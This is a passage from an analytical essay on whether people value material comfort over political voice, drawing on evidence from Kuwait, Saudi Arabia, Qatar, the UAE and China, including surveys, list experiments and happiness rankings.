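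The episode also shows how average income can hide losses. The government could take benefits away from Kuwaitis by revoking their citizenship, without lowering the benefits of those who remained citizens. If 1.5 million citizens shared a fixed sum and the state removed 71,000 of them, citizens' average income from it would rise by almost 5 per cent, even though those removed had lost their share.

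### Saudi Arabia: taxation without representation

Saudi Arabia has never had an elected national parliament. In early 2011, as protests toppled the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt, thousands of Saudis signed petitions asking for one. King Abdullah responded with new spending worth about $130 billion, but no national elections. He promised half a million homes, unemployment benefit, a minimum wage for state employees and 60,000 jobs in the interior ministry, which runs the police. Eibl and Hertog found that threatened rulers tend to combine generosity with preparations for repression, as this package did.

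After the oil price collapsed in 2014, the Saudi government cut ministers' pay by a fifth in September 2016 and cancelled or reduced many of the bonuses and allowances on which civil servants relied. In April 2017, after calls on social media for demonstrations, King Salman restored the allowances. Officials said the budget had turned out better than expected, and outsiders cannot tell how much the calls for protest mattered. The cuts to state employees' income lasted seven months, and there was no vote on imposing or reversing them.

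Saudi Arabia then introduced a value-added tax (VAT), a tax on most sales, at 5 per cent in January 2018. Fuel prices rose at the same time, and within days the king granted state employees an extra 1,000 riyals ($267) a month. In 2020, when the pandemic brought another fall in oil prices, the government stopped that payment in June and raised the tax to 15 per cent in July. If shops passed on the full increase, a household that spent all its income on taxed goods could buy almost 9 per cent less than before. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2021 that the higher rate would last no more than five years, but it was still in force at the start of 2026. The government planned a deficit of 165 billion riyals for that year, about 3.3 per cent of GDP, so it had little room to cut the rate.

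The Saudi government did try to spread the cost. *Refinancing the Rentier State* (Gengler, Shockley and Ewers, 2019) describes the Citizen's Account of 2017, which redirected cash benefits towards poorer citizens. That year the authorities also held princes and businessmen in a luxury hotel until they signed over supposedly ill-gotten wealth. Gengler and colleagues see the detentions partly as an effort to show ordinary people that the rich were paying too.

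Under Ross's rentier effect, people who pay tax should have more reason to demand a say in government. Saudis have complained about the VAT, but it has not led to a movement for an elected parliament. The best-known petitions of recent years came in 2011, seven years before the tax, which is nearly the reverse of the order the theory predicts.

Fear is one obvious explanation. From September 2017 the authorities arrested clerics, academics and activists, including the economist Essam al-Zamil, who had publicly questioned the plan to sell shares in the state oil company. Saudis who want representation have good reason not to say so, and pollsters could not easily count them.

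VAT may also be the wrong kind of tax to make rulers bargain. English and French kings had to bargain because wealthy subjects could hide their money or refuse to pay, but the Saudi state can collect VAT at the till without shoppers' consent. Foreign residents, who make up a large part of the population, pay it too, and Saudis still pay no income tax on their wages. In 2024 oil supplied about 60 per cent of government revenue. Most Saudis may therefore see themselves as receiving money from the state, minus a small deduction.

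Rulers can also offer something other than a vote. Saudi Arabia allowed cinemas to open and women to drive in 2018, and many more women took jobs. Iran's new rulers were in a similar position after the 1979 revolution. *Pathways to instability* (Vlaskamp, 2025) cites figures showing that tax income rose by 95 per cent between 1976 and 1985 while oil income fell by 42 per cent. The regime needed allies it could not buy with oil, so it gave bazaar merchants control of much of the property it had seized. Those with leverage got concessions, but the general public gained no more control over the government.

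It may be too soon to tell, since the European bargains over taxation took generations. The Saudi record is strong evidence against the idea that a new tax quickly produces a demand for representation. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if the state depended mainly on taxing its citizens' incomes, which it has never done.

### What Qataris would protect

Perhaps people in the Gulf mind taxes less than the theory implies. *Persian Gulf public amenable to energy subsidy reforms* (2016) reports a 2011 survey of 730 Gulf nationals by the political scientist Jim Krane, in which only a minority felt entitled to cheap electricity. But the online panel was largely Saudi and did not represent the Gulf population. People may also understate their attachment to state money when surveyed.

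Gengler and colleagues designed two experiments to get around this problem in Qatar, which in 2018 earned more than $175,000 from oil and gas for each of its roughly 350,000 citizens. In early 2016, when oil had fallen to about $27 a barrel, interviewers telephoned a representative sample of 812 Qataris. They asked each person to choose between two baskets, each holding two randomly chosen items, and repeated the task three times. One basket might hold free electricity and government jobs, and the other free health care and no taxes. Because each choice involved a combination, respondents did not have to say outright that they disliked a government policy. The researchers could then estimate how much each item raised or lowered the chance that people would pick its basket.

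In one of the experiments, people imagined that the state had to cut spending and said which benefits they would most want to keep. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| Benefit | Effect on the chance of choosing a basket |
|---|---|
| Free education | +13 |
| Free health care | +9 |
| Free water and electricity | +8 |
| Government job opportunities | +4 (not significant at the 5 per cent level) |
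| Land allotment | 0 |
| Social allowance | −6 |
| No taxes | −9 |
| Marriage allowance | −18 |

These figures show relative preferences, so a negative figure means that Qataris would give up the benefit before the others, not that they dislike it. When interviewers asked how essential each benefit was on a scale from 0 to 10, every benefit except freedom from tax scored between 8.4 and 9.7.

Land surprisingly ranked below free electricity, although land in Qatar can be worth far more. Gengler and colleagues argue that people prefer benefits they are sure to receive. Every citizen gets free schooling, but getting a plot of land requires applying to the royal court, which disappoints many applicants. If this is right, Qataris already value comfort less when it depends on an official's favour. But the experiment did not ask people how likely they thought they were to get each benefit, and they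 may have chosen schools and clinics simply because almost every family uses them.

The other experiment covered areas of government spending. Education and health each made a basket about 18 percentage points more likely to win. International investment made it 10 points less likely, and involvement in regional crises 24 points less likely, the largest effect in either experiment. Qatar's rulers had spent heavily on political and military involvement in Libya, Egypt and Syria, and did not need to consult citizens about it.

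Both experiments forced people to choose, so in early 2017 the researchers asked another 788 Qataris which of four ways of closing the deficit would be most acceptable. Thirty per cent chose a new tax on goods and services, 23 per cent lower allowances, 12 per cent charges for water and electricity, and 7 per cent lower public salaries. Another 27 per cent rejected all four, and the true figure may well be higher because interviewers never offered that answer. Among people aged about 27 to 50, those with below-average incomes were more likely to reject all four. An estimated 37 per cent of the richest quarter chose the tax, compared with 23 per cent of the poorest quarter. This gap is not surprising, since such a tax takes a larger share of small incomes, but Gengler and colleagues suggest that rich Qataris also expect to get more of the money back through their connections.

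Neither survey measured what Qataris would give up for political influence, but the government put a related question to them in a 2024 referendum. Under Qatar's constitution, 30 of the 45 seats on the Shura Council, which advises on laws and approves the budget, were to be elected, and the first elections took place in October 2021. The electoral law excluded many citizens whose families had settled in Qatar after 1930, and members of one large tribe, the Al Murrah, protested. Three years later the emir, Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani, proposed to appoint all 45 members himself, saying that electoral competition had strained relations between families and tribes. In the referendum three weeks after his proposal, 90.6 per cent of voters approved the constitutional changes, on an official turnout of 84 per cent.

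Some Qataris probably preferred appointments, especially those whom the electoral law had shut out. But Qatar has no political parties, nobody ran an organised campaign for a "no" vote, and opposing the emir in public carries risks. It is therefore impossible to tell from the referendum result how much of the support was real agreement and how much was preference falsification, in which people hide their opinions because honesty seems dangerous. The emir also did not have to cut benefits to get his way or raise them to compensate for the lost vote. Qatar had not even introduced the VAT that the Gulf states agreed on in 2016.

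### What happened when oil prices fell in the 1980s

All three governments had large reserves or could borrow easily in recent years, but the 1980s were harder. The price of oil fell from about $37 a barrel in 1980 to under $20 after 1986, and Saudi oil revenue fell from $102 billion to $28.5 billion in six years. Vlaskamp compared 29 oil states and found that the fall in prices helped destabilize eleven of them, which had riots, coups or sudden changes to their institutions. The other eighteen either stayed calm or had troubles that Vlaskamp attributes to other causes.

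Vlaskamp used qualitative comparative analysis, which sorts countries by the conditions they meet and looks for combinations that go with an outcome. All eleven unstable countries depended heavily on oil exports but earned less than about $2,000 per person from oil. Nearly all also had one of three political features: widespread clientelism (favours in return for political support), as in Nigeria and Mexico; relatively broad public services, as in Algeria and the Soviet Union; or political freedom, as in Venezuela and Ecuador. Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Oman and the Emirates earned too much oil money per person to fit any pattern.

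The findings about specific combinations are less secure than the finding about income. Each combination covers only three or four countries. Vlaskamp set the dividing line for clientelism partly after seeing where the countries fell, which the method permits, but this makes a good fit easier to obtain. The tables are inconsistent about whether Algeria had low oil income per person. Vlaskamp also had to judge whether each crisis was due to oil. Kuwait's parliament closed in 1986, for example, but Vlaskamp attributes that to a stock market crash, terrorism and disputes over corruption.

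The Gulf governments mostly protected their citizens when they lost most of their oil revenue. Saudi Arabia delayed development projects but avoided severe austerity. Oman borrowed and drew on its reserves to keep up public employment, and its sultan set up new advisory bodies. Kuwait, which had savings abroad, aimed its spending cuts at foreigners and quickly dropped plans for new charges and taxes when the public objected. These autocrats left the main benefits for citizens in place, which is the best evidence against the claim that comfort without political control is insecure. Most of those benefits also survived the 2014 fall in oil prices.

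When oil prices fell in the 1980s, poorer autocracies such as Cameroon, the Republic of Congo, Nigeria and Gabon dismissed public workers and let services decline while largely sparing the political elite. This suggests that oil revenue per person matters more than a ruler's goodwill in protecting citizens from a downturn. A rich ruler can afford to wait for the price to recover, but we cannot tell from the 1980s what such a ruler would do if it never recovered.

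Elected governments made painful cuts too. Venezuela had South America's most stable democracy, but price rises in 1989 set off riots in which hundreds and possibly thousands of people died. Ecuador and Trinidad and Tobago also went through austerity and unrest, and much later Alaska's elected politicians reduced the state's oil dividend. Comparing these democracies directly with the Gulf monarchies would be unfair, because Norway was the only free country in Vlaskamp's sample with a lot of oil money per person.

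Elections did give people a peaceful way to respond. Norway's prime minister lost a vote of no confidence in 1986 over a higher charge on petrol, and a new government took over. In Trinidad and Tobago the opposition won 33 of the 36 seats in parliament that year by promising to reverse the decline. It could not bring the oil money back, and voters were soon disappointed with it too, but they had been able to remove the previous government. A Kuwaiti widow who loses her citizenship cannot vote out the people in charge, and Kuwaitis who are still citizens cannot do so either while the Assembly is suspended.

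## The United Arab Emirates: high life satisfaction without competitive elections

People in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) rate their lives about as highly as Americans do, although they cannot vote their government out. This counts against the view that comfort without political voice must feel bad. The ratings, known as life evaluations, come from the Gallup World Poll, which asks people to place themselves on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026), in *International evidence on happiness and social media*, averaged the answers from 2023 to 2025 for the latest World Happiness Report. The UAE scored 6.821 and ranked 21st of 147 countries, while the United States scored 6.816 and ranked 23rd. Allowing for sampling error, the UAE could rank anywhere from 12th to 31st, so the two countries are effectively level.

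Residents also seem pleased with their freedom. Gulf Today (2026) reported that the UAE ranked fourth in the world for satisfaction with the freedom to make life choices. The exact rank means little, because Gulf Today's *UAE ranks 1st in Arab world and 21st worldwide in World Happiness* (2025) had put the country 23rd a year earlier. If both ranks use three-year averages, they share two years of interviews, so the jump of 19 places is more likely to mean that many countries have nearly the same score than that life in the UAE suddenly became freer.

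Emiratis have little political freedom. Seven hereditary rulers hold all executive, legislative and judicial authority, and political parties are illegal. The rulers appoint half of the 40 members of the Federal National Council, which advises on federal laws, and citizens chosen by the rulers elect the other half. Fewer than 7,000 citizens were allowed to vote in the first election in 2006, and almost 400,000 were in 2023. Council members can question ministers and suggest changes to bills, but they cannot block a law or remove a minister. Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives the country 18 points out of 100, including 5 of the 40 available for political rights. The United States got 81, its lowest score since the scale began in 2002, according to L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index* (2026).

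### Personal choices and power over government

Both results can be correct because they measure different things. Gallup asks whether people are satisfied with their "freedom to choose what you do with your life", which an Emirati may take to mean choosing what to study, whether to start a business or where to travel. Freedom House's political rights score depends on who controls the government, so it can be low even where people have a wide choice of careers but no say over the law.

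This explains only part of the gap. Freedom House also rates personal freedoms, such as changing jobs or homes, owning property, choosing a spouse and being free from economic exploitation. It gave the UAE 1 point out of 4 on each of the four items in this group. Experts and residents therefore disagree about personal freedom as well.

Freedom House and Gallup disagree partly because being free differs from being satisfied with one's freedom. Freedom House assesses what laws and officials allow, including for maids who cannot easily leave their employers. People may be satisfied with their freedom because they do not want to do anything the state forbids, or because they grew up somewhere with fewer choices. Gallup's question also does not distinguish choices that courts protect from those that officials merely tolerate, a difference that can matter greatly, as it did for Kuwaitis who lost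 their citizenship.

The World Happiness Report ranks countries using only the ladder answers and does not claim to measure political rights. Helliwell and colleagues try to explain those answers with six factors, including income, health and satisfaction with personal freedom, but none of the six concerns elections. In their data, a country where 10 percentage points more people are satisfied with their freedom tends to score about 0.15 points higher on the ladder, other factors being equal. That suggests people value control over their own lives, but it does not show how much they value a vote.

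### What citizens receive, and the attempt to make them self-reliant

Emirati citizens have plenty to be satisfied with. They get free schooling and health care and help with housing, and most live on state salaries. They pay no income tax, though the government introduced a 5 per cent VAT in 2018.

The rulers came to see this dependence as a problem. *Bedouins into Bourgeois*, by the political scientist Calvert Jones, studies their campaign to make the population more entrepreneurial, market-friendly and civic-minded. Massimo's *For the Emirates, an à la carte Enlightenment?* reports that the state used new school curricula, public spectacles and festivals. Jones, quoted by the Middle East Institute, describes the citizen the government hoped for as highly patriotic, less dependent on the government and uninterested in politics.

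To learn what the rulers wanted and why, Jones did extensive ethnographic fieldwork and interviewed people involved, including a ruling monarch. Jones then used surveys and experiments to test whether the campaign had changed citizens' attitudes. The campaign had made them more patriotic, but it had also discouraged the attitudes that were supposed to help the economy. Jones describes this as "crowding out", in which one motive displaces another. Perhaps young people who are constantly told how much the nation values them come to feel entitled to a comfortable government job.

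Survey answers may not match career decisions, and the government has since turned to stronger incentives. Since 2021 it has topped up the pay of many Emiratis in private firms and required larger firms to employ more of them. But private jobs that exist because of a subsidy and a quota are still partly a state benefit, as they were in Kuwait.

If the campaign had worked as planned, citizens would have gained some leverage because the economy would have needed their work. The rulers apparently hoped that people could become independent in business but not in politics. Jones's findings suggest that they got more loyalty and less independence. Loyalty may also raise the happiness figures, since proud citizens might describe life in the country slightly more favorably to a telephone interviewer.

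### The workers who can be sent home

Foreigners do most of the work in the UAE and make up well over 80 per cent of the population. They include bankers and engineers as well as builders, drivers and maids. Under the sponsorship system, a worker's right to live in the country usually depends on an employer. Reforms have made it easier to change jobs, but workers who lose their job generally have to find another within a limited time or leave.

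These workers have little leverage in practice, even though the economy would stop without them, because the state can deport those who organise and employers can recruit replacements abroad. After construction workers at the Dubai firm Arabtec went on strike over pay in 2013, the authorities ordered dozens of them out of the country. Being needed as a group gives people little power if each of them is replaceable and acting together is illegal. Oil and a workforce with no right to stay therefore both free the rulers from depending on their citizens.

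### Whose satisfaction the average measures

The World Happiness Report covers residents of any nationality, so the UAE's score mostly describes foreigners. The 2017 report separated citizens from foreigners in four Gulf countries, using interviews from 2014 to 2016.

| Country | All residents | Citizens | Non-citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 6.65 | 7.11 | 6.57 |
| Saudi Arabia | 6.34 | 6.45 | 6.13 |
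| Kuwait | 6.10 | 6.58 | 5.85 |
| Bahrain | 6.09 | 5.64 | 6.41 |

Citizens account for only about 15 per cent of the UAE average. According to the UAE Government's *World Happiness Report-2024*, they would have ranked 12th in the world that year on their own, two places above the United States. The figures for each group may rest on only a few hundred interviews and could easily be off by 0.2 points, but Emirati citizens were clearly not less satisfied than Americans. In an earlier survey of Gulf nationals, Gallup classed 63 per cent of Emiratis as "thriving", meaning they rated their present life at 7 or higher and expected it to reach at least 8, compared with a median of 43 per cent for high-income countries.

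Kuwait and Bahrain had almost the same score when citizens and foreigners were counted together. Kuwait scored 0.94 points higher among citizens, and Bahrain scored 0.56 points higher among foreigners. Citizens' scores show how the authoritarian bargain feels to the people it is meant for, but an assessment of how good a society is for everyone living there should include foreigners.

Changes in whom Gallup surveys have also moved the UAE's ranking. In 2012 Gallup interviewed people face to face and only in Arabic, which excluded more than half of all adults, according to its *Country Data Set Details* (2025). Gallup then began to include non-Arabs. *UAE, Saudi, Qatar climb Bahrain, Kuwait fall in happiness ranking* (Anderson, 2018) attributes the country's fall from 14th place in 2013 to 28th in 2016 to this change. The fall therefore does not necessarily mean that life in the UAE got worse.

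The sample still has gaps. In 2024 Gallup interviewed 1,000 people by mobile phone in Arabic, English, Hindi or Urdu. Labourers who spoke only Bengali or Nepali could not take part, although Gallup offered Bengali and Malayalam in Oman that year. The people left out probably include many of the lowest-paid. If they made up a tenth of adults and rated their lives at 5.5 on average, including them would noticeably lower the UAE's latest score, to about 6.69, or roughly 30th place. The country would still rank well above most democracies.

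### Whether people answer honestly

Residents have reasons to be careful about what they tell strangers. In March 2011, 133 Emiratis signed a petition for an elected parliament with real powers. The authorities arrested five activists within weeks and stripped seven Islamists of citizenship later that year. Forstenlechner, Rutledge and Alnuaimi write that the state had earlier dealt with Islamist critics by "quiet marginalization" and by helping them return to mainstream society, but now faced accusations of creating a climate of fear. The UAE ranks 158th of 180 countries for press freedom, according to State Media Monitor (2026). Foreigners also know they can be deported.

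Some answers about the state of the country look guarded. Semafor's *'No problems' in UAE, one third of residents say* (2026) reported that when Gallup asked people in 107 countries about the most important problem, 32 per cent of UAE residents said there were no problems, more than anywhere else. Kuwait and Bahrain came second and third, although they were only 40th and 55th in the latest ladder ranking. If contentment explained the answer, we would expect Finland or Denmark to be at the top. Respondents may have been cautious, or many foreigners may not think of the country's problems as theirs to discuss. The National's *Gallup poll to examine region* reported that Gallup does not ask some of its questions in certain countries for fear of offending local sensibilities.

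The ladder question is much safer to answer, because people can say that their own lives are going badly without criticising anyone. In the latest ranking Egypt scored 3.862, Iran 5.151 and Afghanistan 1.446, so people under repressive governments are willing to give low answers. Bahraini citizens rated their lives at 5.64 in the years after their government crushed the 2011 uprising. UAE residents have also complained to Gallup about the cost of living, and around 2010 only 48 per cent were satisfied with the supply of good, affordable housing.

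Fear could still raise the UAE's score somewhat. If one respondent in five added two points out of caution, the true average would be about 6.42 and the country would rank around 45th. Researchers could test for this with a list experiment, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones. This method has been used in China. Without such a test, the low scores from other repressive states are the best evidence available, and they suggest most of the satisfaction in the UAE is real.

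### What the satisfaction proves

Defenders of the Emirati system argue that it gives people what they most want from a government. Gallup (2025) reports that 90 per cent of residents said in 2010 that they felt safe walking alone at night, and that the UAE ranked among the top ten countries for perceived safety in the 2025 Global Safety Report. The UAE also tied with China for the highest score in a recent survey of trust in government, according to The Global Filipino Magazine's *UAE ranks highest worldwide in 2026 government trust survey* (2026), though people are more likely to be cautious when asked about their government than about their own lives.

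The defenders' best argument about migrants is that they chose to come. Many earn more than twice what they could at home, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE ranked as happiest country in Arab world* (2018). In a 2018 ranking of 117 countries by foreign residents' satisfaction, the UAE came 19th, ahead of Britain and Germany. Beyond the UAE, a study of some 36,000 migrants from more than 150 countries found that people were generally happier after moving, according to the Migration Policy Institute's *Does Migration Increase Happiness?* Anyone who thinks that a Pakistani driver in Dubai is worse off than he believes has to explain why the driver's own judgement should not count.

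The migrants Gallup surveys are a selected group. People who expect to do badly abroad tend to stay at home, and those who fall ill, lose their jobs or get into disputes often have to leave. Suppose 100 workers arrive, of whom 80 would rate their lives at 7 and 20 at 4, for an average of 6.4. If the 20 unhappy workers go home before the survey, the average rises to 7 although no one's life has improved. In a country where unhappy workers could settle and vote, they would still be in the sample.

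Satisfaction also depends on whom people compare themselves with. *The well-being of newly regularized migrant workers* found that in Switzerland, more than 80 per cent of both undocumented workers and those who had recently gained legal status thought they were more satisfied than people in their country of origin. The undocumented workers rated their life satisfaction at 6.93 on average, slightly above the UAE's ladder score, although the two questions differ. So people can be quite satisfied even when the state could expel them. Workers with legal status averaged 7.92, which may mean that security matters a good deal, though the two groups could differ in other ways.

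Gallup notes that migrants may become less satisfied with their incomes over time as they start to compare themselves with better-off natives. A system that sends workers home when their jobs end may keep satisfaction high partly because fewer of them stay long enough to make that comparison.

The main worry about citizens' high scores is adaptation, in which people get used to their circumstances and stop minding what they lack. Adaptation is incomplete, however. The World Happiness Report of 2017 cites strong evidence that disability and unemployment keep lowering life evaluations, and notes that migrants' ratings come to resemble those of their new neighbours. High scores in the UAE are therefore unlikely to be mere resignation. But that evidence concerns changes people have experienced. Most Emiratis have never had a vote that could change their government, so they may not think of one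 when they imagine their best possible life. Their indifference to elections would be stronger evidence if they could freely hear and discuss the case for them.

The Emirati results are still strong evidence against the claim that people without political voice must feel that their lives are bad. If welfare consists entirely of how people's lives feel to them, the UAE does about as well as the United States. The results have much less bearing on whether the comfort is secure, because the ladder question is about life now, and a national average barely changes when disaster strikes a small group. In Kuwait, for example, the 71,000 people recorded as losing citizenship are about 1.4 per cent of the roughly five million residents. If each had fallen four steps on the ladder, the national average would have dropped by about 0.06 points.

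## China and Singapore: consent earned by rising incomes

Neither China nor Singapore can rely on oil revenue. China uses far more oil than it produces and Singapore has none, so both governments grew rich by getting people to work, save and invest. That should give their people more economic leverage than most Gulf citizens have, even where they have little or no say through elections.

The contrast with the Gulf is a matter of degree. Urban land in China belongs to the state, and local governments have long raised money by selling the right to use it, which is a kind of rent. Those sales brought in 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 but only 4.9 trillion in 2024. Singapore's government funds about a fifth of its spending from returns on its reserves. But land in Shanghai is valuable only because the people there are productive, so this rent depends on the domestic economy in a way that Qatar's gas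 income does not.

### Performance in place of votes

The Communist Party has ruled China since 1949. Citizens vote directly only for village committees and the two lowest tiers of legislatures, and the party largely controls who can stand. The sociologist Dingxin Zhao, in *Politics of Legitimacy*, distinguishes three reasons why people might accept a state's power. They may share its ideology, respect the procedures by which it chooses leaders, such as elections, or value the public goods it provides. Zhao thinks the last of these, performance legitimacy, has become increasingly important in China.

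What people expect of a state depends on why they accept it. In an earlier book in Chinese, *合法性的政治* (2017), Zhao argues that people who accept a state for its procedures will put up with even a terrible decision if officials reached it in the recognised way. Believers in an ideology may follow the state in a disastrous direction. People who accept a state for its performance make no such allowances if it stops delivering. In a passage quoted in The Politic's *Performance Legitimacy*, Zhao calls this kind of legitimacy "intrinsically unstable" because a broken promise immediately leads to a political crisis. An American president can preside over a recession without anyone questioning the constitution, but a party that rules because it brings prosperity has fewer other grounds for its rule.

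In *Is the Chinese Communist Regime Legitimate?*, the political scientist Elizabeth Perry doubts that approval of good results counts as legitimacy. Max Weber, who founded the study of legitimacy, wanted to know why people keep obeying some governments that perform badly, which such approval cannot explain. Perry considers whether the party has a deeper source of acceptance in its revolutionary history, but thinks its current practices may be weakening that source. Wang Qishan, then the party's anti-corruption chief, cited this history in 2015. If Zhao is right, China's leaders are under constant pressure to deliver good results, and support should fall soon after growth does. Support would survive a longer period of failure if the party can also draw on its history.

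### The Harvard surveys

*Understanding CCP Resilience* (Cunningham, Saich and Turiel, 2020), from Harvard's Ash Center, presents the longest independent record of what Chinese people think of their government. In eight surveys between 2003 and 2016, a Chinese polling firm interviewed more than 31,000 people face to face in cities and villages. Respondents rated each level of government from 1 (very dissatisfied) to 4 (very satisfied). The table gives the percentage who chose 3 or 4 in five of the surveys.

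| Level of government | 2003 | 2004 | 2009 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 86.1 | 82.1 | 95.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 |
| Provincial | 75.0 | 77.0 | 89.2 | 83.6 | 81.7 |
| County | 52.0 | 62.3 | 74.8 | 62.8 | 73.9 |
| Township | 43.6 | 55.9 | 61.5 | 54.8 | 70.2 |

Cunningham and colleagues emphasise that satisfaction rose at every level of government. For local government, though, the rise depends heavily on the first and last surveys. Counties and townships scored about the same in 2015 as in 2004, and then township satisfaction jumped by 15 points in a single year. Opinion may have changed that fast, but a difference in who took part could also have caused the jump. The gap between levels of government is more reliable, since it appears in every survey. People were happiest with the government furthest from them, whereas Americans tend to prefer their local politicians.

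There is fairly good evidence that people's answers reflected changes in their lives. When the surveys began, China's new leaders, Hu Jintao and Wen Jiabao, were starting to build a basic safety net for people who had not benefited from the boom. The share of villagers with basic medical insurance rose from 32 per cent in 2005 to 82.8 per cent in 2011. Satisfaction then grew most among poorer people and in the inland regions. It was also higher in places that spent more of their budgets on schools, health and welfare. Once Cunningham and colleagues took such local conditions into account, most of the difference in satisfaction between rich and poor respondents disappeared.

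Hu and Wen did not have to win an election, but many observers had begun to wonder whether resentment among the poor would threaten the party, and some of its leaders shared the concern. The episode resembles Oman's turn to welfare, except that Qaboos already faced a rebellion, while the Chinese leaders acted when one was only a possibility.

### What people say when nobody can tell

More than half of the respondents in 2003 said they were dissatisfied with their township government, so fear did not suppress all criticism. But criticizing Beijing is riskier, and some of the central government's lead in satisfaction may therefore be preference falsification, which is also a concern with surveys in the Gulf.

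A list experiment gets round this by never asking anyone directly about the sensitive subject. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group reads three harmless statements, such as "I consider myself a sports fan", and says how many are true, but not which. The other group reads the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support Comrade Xi Jinping's leadership". Suppose the first group agrees with 1.4 statements on average and the second with 2.1. Because the groups were chosen at random, the extra 0.7 must come from the added statement, which means about 70 per cent of people support Xi. Nobody can tell whether a particular person who answered "two" supports him.

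The method doesn't hide the answer of someone who agrees with all four statements or with none, so researchers choose the harmless statements so that few people will accept all of them or reject all of them. The method is also less precise than a direct question, because differences in how much people like sports, for example, add noise to both averages.

The political scientists Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick ran such experiments online in June and November 2020, each with about 2,000 people and quotas to match the census for age, sex, income and province. They also put the same statements to people directly. The direct figures below are from June, and the November figures were almost identical.

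| Statement | Agree when asked directly | Agree in the list experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Supports Xi Jinping's leadership | 94% | 65–70% |
| The government works for the people | 91% | about 65% |
| China's system of government is best | 86% | just over 50% |

When asked directly, 64 per cent of respondents said they would not join a protest, and only 8 per cent of those, or about 5 per cent of the whole sample, gave fear as the reason. In the list experiment, nearly 40 per cent of all respondents indicated that fear would keep them away. Discontent was not concentrated among educated city dwellers, whom scholars usually regard as the party's main critics.

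Carter, Carter and Schick treat their estimates of support as upper limits, because people who worry about surveillance may be guarded even in a list experiment. But the estimates may instead be too low. Timothy Frye and colleagues, who pioneered this use of the method in Russia, later found that list experiments also understated the popularity of uncontroversial figures, probably because people count less carefully when a list is longer. Part of the fall in China could have the same cause.

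Other experiments had similar results. Hickel compares five of them in *Support for government in China*. The earliest, which Wenfang Tang added to a 2013 survey, lowered measured trust in the national government by only 4 points, but it had technical weaknesses. In the others, trust in or support for national leaders or the central government ranged from 62 to 77 per cent. Most Chinese people therefore probably did support their government, though by a much smaller majority than the direct surveys suggest. They also had good reason to in 2020, when China had largely suppressed Covid and the virus was spreading freely in Europe and America.

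### The protests of November 2022

Two years later the government's handling of Covid had become a grievance. On 24 November 2022 a fire in a block of flats killed ten people in Ürümqi, a city in the far west that had spent more than three months under lockdown. Many people believed that barriers had trapped the residents, which officials denied. Within days crowds protested in Shanghai, Beijing, Wuhan, Chengdu and other cities. Some held up blank sheets of paper to represent what they could not say, and a few in Shanghai called on Xi to step down. On 7 December the government dropped most of its Covid controls.

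The protesters got what most of them wanted within two weeks, without a vote, a party or a union, though their protests may not have been the only reason. The controls had started to fail against a more infectious variant, local governments were running out of money for testing, and Beijing had already relaxed some rules on 11 November. The economy was also suffering. Shortly before the fire, workers at Foxconn's huge iPhone factory in Zhengzhou had fought with police over pay and conditions, and the company offered recruits 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) each to leave. A government funded by gas exports could have kept its factories shut for longer.

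The public had no influence over how the policy ended. The government lifted the controls in winter, before it had fully vaccinated many of the oldest people, and Hong Xiao and colleagues later estimated 1.87 million excess deaths over the next two months. No minister had to explain this to an elected parliament. Police traced and detained some of the demonstrators.

The government also still punishes people who try to use their constitutional rights. The constitution guarantees freedom of assembly and demonstration, but the UK government's *Country policy and information note* (2026) states that the party does not tolerate protests that challenge its leadership. Cheng Xiaofeng, a former police officer in Hunan who criticised the Covid controls, applied in 2021 to hold a public protest. According to Civicus Monitor, a court sentenced Cheng in January 2026 to three and a half years in prison,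 reportedly over online speech and support for other activists. Sudden protests across a dozen cities may change a policy, but the authorities can easily find and arrest anyone who tries to build a lasting organisation.

### Support as growth slows

China's economy grew by about 10 per cent a year in the 2000s. The target for 2026 is 4.5 to 5 per cent, which AFP's *China's third-quarter growth narrowly beats forecasts* calls the lowest in decades. Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026) puts growth in the first nine months at 4.6 per cent. Average disposable income rose by 4.4 per cent after inflation over the same period, so the party is still delivering rising incomes, though more slowly.

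Young people have done worse. Urban unemployment among 16- to 24-year-olds, excluding students, reached 18.9 per cent in August, according to Cheng Siwei's *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* (2026). That equalled the highest rate under the current counting method. The rate is always high in August because new graduates are looking for work, and by October it had fallen to 17.2 per cent, according to Eastmoney's *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026). It was still more than four times the rate for people aged 30 to 59.

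Slower growth seems to have weakened Chinese people's belief that the system is fair. In surveys led by the sociologist Martin Whyte between 2004 and 2014, they mostly blamed poverty on lack of ability or effort, which helped explain why rapidly growing inequality had not caused a revolt. *Is It Me or the Economic System?*, by Mazzocco and Kennedy, reports that the share who agreed that effort is always rewarded in China fell from 62 per cent in 2004 to 28 per cent in 2023. By then, unequal opportunity had risen from fifth place to first among the explanations for poverty, and in every income group, more people than before felt that their own family's finances had got worse.

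The early surveys used interviewers, but the 2023 ones ran through Alipay, a payment app, according to the South China Morning Post. People may answer more frankly on a phone than to an interviewer, or more cautiously, and app users differ from other people even after weighting. The change in method probably can't explain all of the 34-point drop. But the drop came just after the Covid lockdowns, and some of the pessimism may have since faded. *Chinese Public Broadly Confident in China's Economy*, by Dong, Kafura and colleagues, reports that most people surveyed in spring 2025 were broadly confident about the economy despite a property slump and weaker consumer spending.

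None of these questions measures support for the party. Someone can think the economy is unfair and still prefer the party to any alternative, or blame local officials and trust Beijing to correct them. *Getting Ahead in Today's China*, an academic paper on the same surveys, predicts more scepticism but no imminent threat to stability. Mazzocco and Kennedy expect people to respond in ways less risky than protest, such as doing the minimum at work, spending less or leaving the country. American officials stopped ten times as many Chinese migrants at the southern border in 2023 as in the year before.

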